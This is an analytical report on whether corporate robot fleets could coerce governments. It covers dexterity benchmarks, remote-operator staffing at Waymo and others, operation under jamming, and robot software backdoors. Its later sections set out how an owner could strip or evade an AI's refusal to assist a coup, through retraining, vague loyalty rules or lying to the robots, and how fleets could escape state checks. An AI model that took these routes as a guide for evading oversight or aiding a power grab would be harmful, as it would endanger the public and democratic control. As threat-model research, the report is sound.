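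Pei warns against treating results from separate papers as a leaderboard, so these figures should not be used to compare how well robots perform in factories, homes and simulation. Even two scores from the same study may not be directly comparable. In HandsOn, GPT-6 scored 5.2 per cent and the best trained model scored 29.1 per cent, but under different conditions. GPT-6 had to choose a target for each finger joint, without demonstrations or a ready-made grasp, and about 40 per cent of its attempts ended because it ran out of permitted turns.

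The results depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the robot. Mercedes and Google picked a job that suited the machine, in which the same kind of part came up repeatedly. Holson picked jobs that he thought existing methods could not do, so 52 per cent on his list is more impressive than it sounds. Sample sizes also differ widely. Xu and colleagues' robot made only 40 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between just under half and about three quarters.

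Time limits can change which model ranks first. Luo and colleagues allowed roughly three times as long as a skilled human operator needed. When they counted only attempts that finished within the operator's time, the leading model fell from 29.1 to 8.3 per cent and dropped to sixth place. A customer paying for robot labour by the hour would care about the lower figure.

In simulation, a short program decides whether each attempt succeeded, and that program can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited such programs in three other benchmarks and found 61 faults. One program credited a robot with placing a computer mouse on a stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 centimetres above. Correcting the faults changed the verdict on up to 9.1 per cent of a model's attempts. Simulation can also be easier than reality. Xu and colleagues' model scored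 90 per cent on a simulated benchmark, though the tasks differed from those the physical robot attempted.

### Small errors on long jobs

A repair might have 20 steps, such as fetching a tool, removing a cover and unplugging a cable. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake finishes about 82 per cent of its repairs (0.99²⁰). At 95 per cent per step, it finishes only 36 per cent. If an owner sent out 1,000 robots to do one such repair each, people would need to rescue about 180 of them in the first case and about 640 in the second.

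A robot that can correct its mistakes finishes far more repairs. If the robot with the 95 per cent rate notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it eventually gets 99.5 per cent of its steps right and finishes about 90 per cent of its repairs. Teaching robots to notice errors may therefore be more valuable than making their movements slightly more accurate.

Current models are poor at this. In HandsOn, about two thirds of attempts ran out of time, mostly after the robot had stopped making progress but kept moving its hands. The calculation above also assumes that one step doesn't disturb another, which is often too optimistic. One of the combined tasks was to open a laptop and then use a mouse. The models opened the laptop in 146 attempts, then pushed its screen out of position in 111 of them, and never got the mouse onto its pad.

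### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum and sold thousands of factory robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He was criticizing Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids largely on video of people using their hands. He wrote before Physical Intelligence published its results.

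This plan was inspired by neural networks that learned to transcribe speech and label images from huge amounts of data, apparently with little human guidance. Brooks argues that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a similarly good way to record, store and play back touch.

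Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He cites two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Video of her hands would record their movements but not the sensations that guided them, so on this view a robot trained on it would lack the information it most needed.

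Holson had chosen some of the tasks because he expected them to need force feedback or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence's robots used only cameras and simple pincers, and in a post quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he conceded that he was "wrong on all those counts". He told Scientific American that the robots have no force sensors, but that their wrist cameras are close enough to the fingers to show how the rubber tips and the object bend, which lets the network judge force. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the cameras show the knife flexing and the bread squashing.

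So a robot can do at least some delicate jobs without touch. But Brooks's main claim was about generality, and the results are weaker evidence against that. The robots failed about half the time, and each task needed its own tuning. Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. He also admits that nobody yet knows how a robot with only cameras would do tasks such as finding keys in a pocket. He has still cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

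The match experiment is more consistent with both sides' views than Brooks suggests. The woman did eventually light the match with numb fingertips, so touch seems to have given her not the ability itself but speed and reliability, which robots most lack. Some of the HandsOn failures also suggest that touch would improve reliability. In more than half of the attempts to move a computer mouse and then click it, the fingers pressed a button too early, often while closing around the mouse. A sense of touch might prevent that, but Luo and colleagues did not test it. Running the same tasks with and without touch sensors would do more to settle the dispute than more videos would.

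### How much coercion needs hands

A company that wanted only to frighten or hurt people would not have to wait for robots with general-purpose dexterity. Drones can watch a street, and armed ones can attack from above. A driverless lorry blocks a road better than a row of humanoid robots. If corporate fleets ever threaten state force on open ground, they will probably consist of drones and driverless vehicles.

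Hands matter more indoors because doors, cupboards, valves and switches suit human fingers. A company that seized a power station would gain little bargaining power if nobody could keep it running. Holding a person without injuring them is harder still, and benchmarks that use marbles and socks are far from testing it, because those objects are awkward to handle but don't resist. Failure would also matter far more than a lost point in a test, since a robot that broke somebody's arm could prompt the government to send in the army.

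Dexterity would probably matter more for support work than for combat. Drones need people to load, clean and repair them, and those people need cooks and electricians. Davidson argued that new rulers still depend after a coup on workers who can refuse to cooperate. A firm with a million drones would have the same problem if it had no dexterous robots. Robots that could do the supporting work would let it depend on far fewer people.

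This would matter least at a single factory, where the company already has staff, and most in a national conflict, which would draw on manual work from across the economy.

### A testable threshold

"Human-level dexterity" is too vague to be useful, since a company could claim it after any good demonstration. A better definition would require robots to do jobs that nobody has prepared them for. An outside body could keep a secret list of several hundred everyday jobs, each about 20 steps long, and draw 100 of them on the day of the test. Robots running a single shared model would attempt each job ten times, in buildings and with objects that were new to them and to their makers. Nobody could add training demonstrations after the draw, and any attempt that received human help would count as a failure.

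The fleet would cross the threshold if it completed at least 900 of the 1,000 attempts without serious damage and took, on average, no more than twice as long as an ordinary adult. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Ninety per cent is demanding, because a robot would have to get about 99.5 per cent of its steps right, counting those it corrects itself. But a fleet that met only a lower bar would need a large staff to rescue its robots when they failed.

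HandsOn's 16 tasks without demonstrations come closest to this design, and no model reached 2 per cent on them. The tasks are simulated and perhaps require unusually difficult finger work, so a real fleet with simple grippers might do better on ordinary chores. Companies have begun to claim this kind of generality. Xu and colleagues cite a September 2026 announcement by Figure with "zero-shot 30-home generalization" in its title, meaning that the robot can work in 30 homes without training in them. An outside test of that claim on long jobs would be more informative than any score so far.

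A fleet could fail the full test and still be dexterous enough for some kinds of coercion. A shorter test would be more relevant to holding part of a capital. It would cover doors, stairs, heavy loads and switches in unfamiliar public buildings, with a person trying to obstruct the robots. Robots will probably pass this test sooner. In HandsOn, the trained models already opened a latched door in 54 to 76 per cent of attempts, though nobody was trying to keep it closed.

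## Autonomy without remote operators

Even if robots could get through doors and climb stairs, a fleet steered remotely would need about as many willing operators as machines. Most of the evidence on how far robots can do without those operators comes from self-driving taxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Regulators and politicians have also pressed the taxi companies to disclose information about the people who assist the cars remotely.

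### What a person still supplies

A teleoperated robot depends on a distant person for attention, judgement and steering, so it stops being useful when that person looks away. Delay on the link is also a serious problem. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on a 2026 investigation, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous.

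In remote assistance, the robot keeps control of its own movements while a distant person advises it on unclear situations, such as an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Full autonomy means completing a mission without human help along the way, even when something unexpected happens. A person still chooses the mission and may be able to cancel it.

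Some companies combine these arrangements. Tesla's remote staff mostly give advice and simple commands, but Tesla wrote to Senator Markey that as a last resort they can take over a stopped or barely moving car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo wrote to Markey in February, it had used the tool only in training.

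A fleet crosses the threshold only when it can finish its job without remote help. Staying safe without help is not enough. Aurora sensibly requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway, but a lorry that stops there has not completed its delivery. One way to test a fleet would be to leave every request unanswered for a day and count the missions it completed anyway. No operator appears to have published such a trial.

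### How many operators a fleet needs

A simple formula gives the staff that a fleet needs on duty:

operators needed at once = robots × requests per robot-hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

The first three terms give the minutes of human work that arise each hour, and each operator can supply 60 of them. In teleoperation, one request in effect lasts the whole hour. For a fleet of 10,000 robots, with invented request rates, the results are:

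| Requests per robot-hour | Minutes per request | Operators needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teleoperation) | 60 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 8 |

A company would have to employ more operators than the last column shows. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Keeping a thousand operators on duty therefore takes about 4,200 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

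The formula gives the average number of operators needed, and a company that hired only that many would have long queues whenever requests bunched together. Requests bunch more when many robots run into trouble at once than when they run into trouble separately.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public numbers on remote assistance staffing. On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. At the same ratio, a fleet of 10,000 would need about 233 agents on duty and roughly 1,000 on the payroll.

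Waymo's remote agents are too few to be driving its cars. Seventy agents on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could give each ride less than 1.8 minutes of attention on average.

The ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help, because 70 agents could be handling many short requests or a few long ones. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the driving software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers. The formula should therefore count only requests that need a person, and Waymo has not published that number.

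The fleet has grown since February. A June recall reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) implies an increase of about a third. No newer count of agents seems to be public. With 70 agents, the ratio would now be about one agent for every 57 vehicles, but this is only a guess because Waymo has said that it adjusts its staffing.

The law also affects how many people a fleet employs. According to Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of technological progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. Under the original rule, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles would need more than 3,300 operators on duty, however good its software was. A government worried about corporate fleets could impose a similar minimum,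 though this would raise the industry's costs.

A fleet that resisted the police would probably need more remote operators per robot than Waymo needs per taxi. Taxis drive on roads with lanes and signs, among people who mostly want them to keep moving. Robots in an occupied building would meet far more situations that their makers had not foreseen, some created on purpose. But taxis also ask for help because a wrong guess could kill a passenger. An owner who didn't mind collisions could tell the robots to guess, and so would need fewer operators.

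### What companies withhold

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) to ask how often their remote staff stepped in. All seven refused to tell him. Several said the figure was a trade secret, and May Mobility added that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. That objection has some merit, but the staffing formula depends more on this figure than on any other.

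Markey's office treats the refusals as grounds for doubting how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo's head count limits that doubt. The other six companies gave no head count in their letters, so an outsider can't rule out heavy human involvement, especially at Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars.

Motional reports that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This may reflect a large fall in the need for help, but the share would also have dropped if other kinds of request had multiplied.

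Makers of humanoid robots publish even less on this question, and none of the numbers below shows how often a person had to help. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026) summarises their records up to July. Figure reported that a robot at a BMW plant worked more than 1,250 hours over eleven months, loaded more than 90,000 metal parts and placed over 99 per cent of them correctly in each shift. Agility Robotics reported more than 65,000 working hours at nine customers' sites. Tesla has never published a production count for Optimus, and Elon Musk said in January that its factories were not yet using the robot "in a material way".

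Figure's numbers allow a rough upper estimate of the human help needed to deal with misplaced parts. If the robot placed 1 per cent of the 90,000 parts wrongly, it made 900 errors, or about 0.7 per hour. If each error took a person three minutes to deal with, a fleet of 10,000 such robots doing the same repetitive job would keep about 360 people busy. The robot may also have stopped for other reasons, which Figure's accuracy rate would not include.

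### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and for the first few hours the cars handled dark junctions this way. In some cases, however, the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat at dark junctions, which made the traffic worse. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

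By the formula, if each of the 829 cars normally needs one half-minute answer every two hours, three or four agents can handle the requests. If dark junctions make each car request help every five minutes, the same cars need 83 agents, more than Waymo had on duty for all its cities two months later. These request rates are invented, but the jump is realistic for cars that keep meeting the same problem. Once requests arrive faster than agents can clear them, the queue grows until requests fall or the company adds staff.

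The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations.

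SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis but seems to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also found that at least three stalled cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about the emergency services' experience, but knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

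Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published soon after the power came back, attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead lights. That may be right about the city as a whole, but the cars' problem was a shortage of human attention. They recognised the dark signals, and the filing mentions no general loss of their radio link.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also now mark a whole district as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it lacks. This second change matters more for autonomy because one human decision can replace hundreds of separate answers, but it helps only with kinds of emergency that Waymo has already encountered.

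### Outages in 2026

More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck on 4 July 2026 in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). The mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for rules that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service during heavy rain in November. That is prudent for a taxi firm, but a fleet trying to hold a capital would have to keep operating in bad weather.

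The closest parallel to San Francisco happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped. Many halted in the middle of the road, and the traffic around them kept some passengers inside for nearly two hours.

The cause in Wuhan was apparently different. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026) that so many cars stopping together pointed more to a breakdown in communication with the company's central system than to a fault in the driving software. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states the communication failure as fact and adds that it triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by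 early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Hiring more operators would have helped the San Francisco cars, which were waiting for operators who were too busy. It would not have helped the Wuhan cars, which probably lost their connection to a computer.

Both fleets also fell short of full autonomy, though their daily performance had hidden this. On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars needed less than two minutes of human attention per ride. A confrontation with a government would be much more like the evening of the power cut, when hundreds of machines met the same unfamiliar problem in the same hour. A staffing ratio from normal service is therefore weak evidence that a fleet could operate without remote operators during such a confrontation.

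### Fewer people who could refuse

Autonomy reduces the number of people who could disobey the owner or warn the authorities. The size of this effect depends on which people the company can do without.

If each person who knows of an unlawful plan has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent with five people and 64 per cent with 20, and with 233 a report is almost certain. Cutting 10,000 teleoperators to 233 assistants would therefore give a company most of the possible savings in labour but hardly reduce the risk of exposure, which would fall much further if the company then cut the 233 to a handful.

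Real people are not independent in this way, and an owner would choose the most loyal ones. They also have to understand what they are helping with. At Waymo a request typically takes an agent seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool and gets a question from some other vehicle. Someone who sees a blocked corridor and suggests a way round it might not know that the robots are occupying a ministry. (In a real crisis the news would probably reach the agents within the hour.)

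Remote assistants who did refuse would have more leverage than teleoperators. A teleoperator who walks out stops one robot, while an assistant who walks out at Waymo's ratio leaves 43 vehicles without their usual share of help. In a crisis, the other assistants would be too busy to cover for them. But one assistant is easier to replace than 43 drivers.

Full autonomy would remove the remote operators but leave the executives who gave the order, the engineers who prepared the software, and the technicians and depot staff who keep the machines running.

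### Refusal by the robots' own AI

If no human operators were left to refuse orders, the AI systems controlling the robots might refuse instead. Forethought proposes that developers write rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, that several independent groups test whether the systems comply, and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. It expects some pressure for these safeguards anyway, since people will scrutinise AI used by armies and governments.

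Such a restraint could be stronger than the human one. An owner could not bribe a robot or threaten its family, and if the model refused an order in one body, it would probably refuse in all 10,000. But this uniformity is also a weakness, because the owner would have to defeat the restraint only once, whereas an owner with 10,000 soldiers would have to persuade a great many of them.

An owner that develops its own AI could retrain it to remove the restraint, or install another model without it. This takes skilled people, any of whom might object, but far fewer than operating the fleet remotely would. If AI systems do most of the engineering by then, almost nobody might be needed. Forethought therefore also wants AI that does research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

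A second method would be to keep the restraint but make it vague. In one of Forethought's imagined scenarios, an army's robots learn to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority. A company could do much the same by training its robots to follow all lawful instructions from management, with management's lawyers deciding what is lawful.

The owner might also lie to the robots. A robot that would refuse to fight the police might still keep them out if the owner said they were burglars in disguise. There is a small precedent for a machine accepting a false account. Senator Markey's office cites a finding by federal accident investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company that Markey questioned assured him that its software would ignore dangerous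 advice. The agent was presumably mistaken rather than malicious, but the case shows that a system's own check on human instructions can fail when the human gets the facts wrong. Soldiers believe lies too, but they can compare what they hear with what colleagues, relatives and television tell them, which robots could do only if the owner let them.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that no one person could remove others, including government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement. It adds that leaders may never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity arises.

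Terms of service restrain a robot firm that rents its AI from a supplier, because the supplier can cut off its access. They do little against a firm that holds its own copy of the model, and nothing against one that wrote the model and the terms. Government inspectors could test the software before the robots went to work, but the firm might replace it afterward. To prevent that, the robots would have to accept only software that an outside body had approved. The owner could still open up each robot and change its computer, but this would be slow for a large fleet and would involve many more people.

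The restraint is therefore weakest in a company that develops the AI and owns and operates the robots. Such a company also keeps the most control over its fleet.

### No control room to close

Autonomy would also remove one way for a government to stop a fleet. If the robots depend on remote operators, police can close the building where the operators work, and the robots will eventually stop.

Closing remote assistance centres already gives a government less power over a fleet than it might seem. Waymo's letter lists four centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. If one fails, the system automatically sends its work to the others. American police could close both American centres, but about half of the agents would keep working unless the Philippine government helped. The company would lose some abilities, since only its American staff handle collisions and other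 complex events.

Governments rarely need to raid a company's control room, because companies normally obey orders. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after trouble at construction sites (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Chinese officials went further after the Wuhan incident, suspending new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). Baidu's Wuhan service stayed off the road for about four months and returned in August only in some outlying districts. These measures work because the companies want to stay in business. The control room would matter if a company decided to defy the order.

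Closing it would still cause problems. The fleets of 2026 tend to stop when remote help fails, and not always at the roadside. A city that cut off several thousand robots would have to clear them from its streets. Gioino reports that San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, has already complained that police and other responders have to move Waymo's cars themselves. This happened even though Waymo was trying to help.

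Safety rules may remove some of the state's leverage. iFeng describes a draft Chinese national standard, finished in June 2026, that requires a self-driving system to find a reasonable response on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Wuhan showed why such a rule is needed. Pulling over could satisfy the standard, so companies would not have to build vehicles that can finish their missions alone. But making a car less dependent on its control room for safety also solves part of the harder problem of building one that can.

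A fleet could lose its control room and still depend on people who could refuse, or the reverse. If a company replaced its human assistants with an AI system in a data centre, nobody could refuse, but the police would still have a building to shut. If it instead put all the necessary computing inside the robots but required a person on the spot to approve any use of force, the fleet would have no control room, but its owner would still need people's consent. A fleet would escape both checks only if it did all its computing on board and needed nobody's approval.

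Even then, the owner would probably want to stay in contact with the robots. Without contact it could not call them off, and a company that seized a port to gain a better bargain would have nothing to offer if it couldn't promise to withdraw. The owner would also need to send new orders as events changed and learn what the robots had found. A government with no control room to close could still try to cut that link by disrupting the signals.

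## Operation under jamming and network loss

Besides receiving their owner's orders by radio, robots in a fleet may use satellite signals to work out where they are, send camera images to a distant computer for interpretation, and download new software from their maker. A government could try to stop the fleet by interrupting any of these links. Whether that works depends largely on how long the robots can operate without the lost link.

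### What a fleet receives from outside

Positioning satellites broadcast the time and their own locations, and a receiver that picks up at least four of them can calculate where it is. Without these signals, a delivery drone over open country may get lost within minutes. A warehouse robot is barely affected, because the signals hardly get through a roof and it already navigates by camera or laser.

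When commands stop arriving, a robot does whatever its programmers chose. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that some drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Baidu taxis in Wuhan apparently stopped in the road. Stopping is reasonable for a taxi, but a fleet resisting a government would be defeated if it stopped whenever it lost contact.

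Losing cloud computation does the quickest damage. A robot whose AI model runs in a data centre may still be able to balance when the link fails, but it can no longer plan its next action. Losing software updates matters over weeks, because faults that the maker would have corrected remain, though the fleet keeps its skills.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes tests on the Unitree G1, which connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up and sent a report on its condition every five minutes. One of its programs handled updates and incoming commands. The tests show that Unitree retained a channel for commands in a robot already on the market, but they don't show that it has ever used the channel to redirect a customer's robot. A maker that relied on such a channel would be unable to command or monitor its robots when the network went down.

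### Jamming, deception, shutdown and intrusion

Jamming drowns out a signal with other radio signals. It affects a limited area and ends when the transmitter stops, and a robot can often detect it. A false positioning signal can do more harm because the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one. A robot that relies on that position may go down the wrong street with no sign of a fault.

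A government can also order phone companies to switch off their networks. Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet for about a week during the protests of November 2019. A shutdown affects every robot that uses the public network, but it also interrupts card payments and much other business. Jamming a capital has a similar drawback, since residents, ambulances and possibly the police would lose signals too. A government could probably tolerate this disruption for a few days, which may be as long as a struggle over the capital lasts.

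In an intrusion, somebody gets into the robots' software and stops them or gives them new orders, without interfering with their signals. Better navigation does not prevent this.

### The cost of working without a link

The most direct remedy for a lost link is to put the computer inside the robot. Will Ashford-Brown of Heligan Strategic Insights told Unmanned Airspace that the difficulty of running AI fast enough without a remote server has held back autonomy more than the limits of AI itself. Ashford-Brown works for an investment firm, so this view is not neutral, but it is consistent with the engineering.

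Onboard computing uses power. In an invented example, a walking robot that draws 400 watts from a 2,000 watt-hour battery runs for five hours. Adding a computer that draws 100 watts cuts that to four hours, and the fleet needs 25 per cent more electricity to do the same work.

Extra weight is mainly a problem for aircraft. In *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a speaker says small attack drones in Ukraine grew from seven-inch models in 2022 to 13-inch models in 2024 and 2025 because they had to carry more equipment. Only some of that equipment was for autonomy. A humanoid that can lift 20 kilograms could easily carry an extra kilogram of electronics.

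To navigate without satellites, a robot can measure its own acceleration and turning and add up how far it has gone, but small errors also add up. If the sensor overstates acceleration by a constant amount b, the error in position after t seconds is ½bt². With an overstatement of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Ground robots can do much better by counting steps or wheel turns. Cameras can remove most of the remaining error by recognising landmarks, unless smoke, darkness or a barricade hides them. Interpreting the images takes more computing and therefore more power.

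Coordination is harder to replace. If 100 robots have to block 100 doors, cannot communicate, and each pick a door at random, about 37 doors will have no robot (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The owner can avoid this by assigning the doors beforehand, but if ten robots break down on the way, ten doors stay open, and the other robots receive no report of which ones. Robots without a link work best when the plan needs few changes, and a plan for confronting a government would probably need many.

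### Evidence from Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam heavily and fight largely with unmanned machines. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, 2026) reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on each side. The machines depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and Bondar and Mande write that most crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link.

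Figures for the losses are scarce. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports an Institute for the Study of War estimate, apparently from late 2024, covering two months of Russian attacks with Shahed-type drones. The figure may be too high, because a drone that broke down might look like one that jamming had sent astray. It is also two years old, and both sides have changed their machines since.

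One way to counter jamming is to control drones through a trailing optical fibre, which gives the enemy no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70 per cent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drone fleet, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable restricts how far and how freely a drone can move (Severini, 2026, *War by Other Means*). Each drone also still needs a person to fly it, so a company using this method would depend on willing operators.

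Partial autonomy has spread too. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes add-on software that recognises targets, helps with navigation and controls the final approach. Typically a person selects the target and the drone flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres alone. DroneXL (2026) cites Bondar's finding that this raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. According to The Decoder, the finding comes from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Manufacturers have products to sell and may exaggerate, but the gain would be large even if the figures were considerably overstated.

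The same technique works at longer range. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes drones such as the American-developed Hornet, which can strike targets 30 to 200 kilometres away, homing in on them semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, also says self-guidance makes such drones harder to stop. The strike count excludes drones that missed, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

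In Kyiv, jamming largely works, but drones still get through. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote on 2 December 2026 that the capital's defences block both satellite positioning and radio control. In his account, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the drones that now hit Kyiv guide themselves and strike practically "at random". Attacks on the city that day killed at least nine people and injured 49. Beskrestnov has an interest in praising the defences, but if he is right, autonomy lets jammed drones still do harm without letting them choose where. A company could use such drones to terrorise a city, but to hold a particular port it would need machines that could reach it reliably.

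Observers disagree about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous drones. Severini writes that both sides in the Ukraine war have, and that these drones have killed soldiers. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though they also call Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" and say that it comes closest. The dispute seems to be mainly about words, since a drone that finds and attacks a target by itself is autonomous for one part of a mission that people planned and prepared. A programmer in the National Guard calls the current state "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. KSE Institute (2026), a Kyiv research centre, lists navigation without satellites as a priority for the Ukrainian industry and notes that people still supervise most military AI.

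The staffing figures support the more cautious reading. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical strike with one small drone. Severini recounts an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones and ground robots took Russian positions with no Ukrainian soldier on the battlefield. According to The Decoder, people were steering the ground robots by remote control.

### How much carries over to a city

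Nearly all of this evidence concerns aircraft. A ground robot that loses its link has some advantages. It can stand still while its computer works, without having to stay airborne. Streets and corridors are full of landmarks it can navigate by. Walls also weaken a jammer's signal, though they weaken the owner's too. A company could run the robots over a wired network on its own site, where jamming would then hardly matter.

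The comparison is less favourable to the company in a capital. The autonomy best supported by evidence covers the last kilometre before a drone explodes, which takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Shahed drones guide themselves for much longer, but mostly through empty air. Robots occupying a ministry would have to operate autonomously for days, among people and without a fixed target to determine what they do next.

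Civilian robot operators also lack practice against jamming. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", because the other side always develops a countermeasure. A paper on drone training from LSE (2026) warns that unmanned systems made today will be vulnerable to new forms of electronic warfare within six months. Armies keep up because they lose machines every day and have engineers who find out why. A company could test its robots against jammers it bought or built, but not against any the army had kept secret. It would have to learn to counter those during the confrontation, and it would need engineers willing to do that work.

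### Taking over robots through their software

Someone who got into a fleet's software might take it over even if it could ignore jamming. Security researchers have found serious flaws in commercial robots, most publicly in Unitree's. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that the company sold its Go1 robot dog with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers around the world. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a worse flaw in four other models, two of them humanoids. It gave an attacker complete control, and according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, one infected robot could infect others nearby without further human help. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two more ways to take over a G1, for which owners had no confirmed patch in late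 August.

Unitree may be no more careless than other robot makers. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, although they partly broke its encryption. Unitree's robots are also cheap and popular, so more researchers examine them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six platforms and finds very uneven security, with Boston Dynamics' Spot widely treated as the benchmark. Robots used by militaries can also be insecure. The survey covers one that allied armed forces use for guarding perimeters and scouting, in which a Spanish agency disclosed several significant vulnerabilities in October 2025.

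Jorge Pena Queralta, a robotics expert at the Swiss university ZHAW, considers the university's own humanoid secure and notes that the flaw disclosed in September 2025 required an attacker to be close to the robot. That requirement protects a robot in a laboratory better than a fleet that works in public, where attackers can get close more easily and one robot can infect the next.

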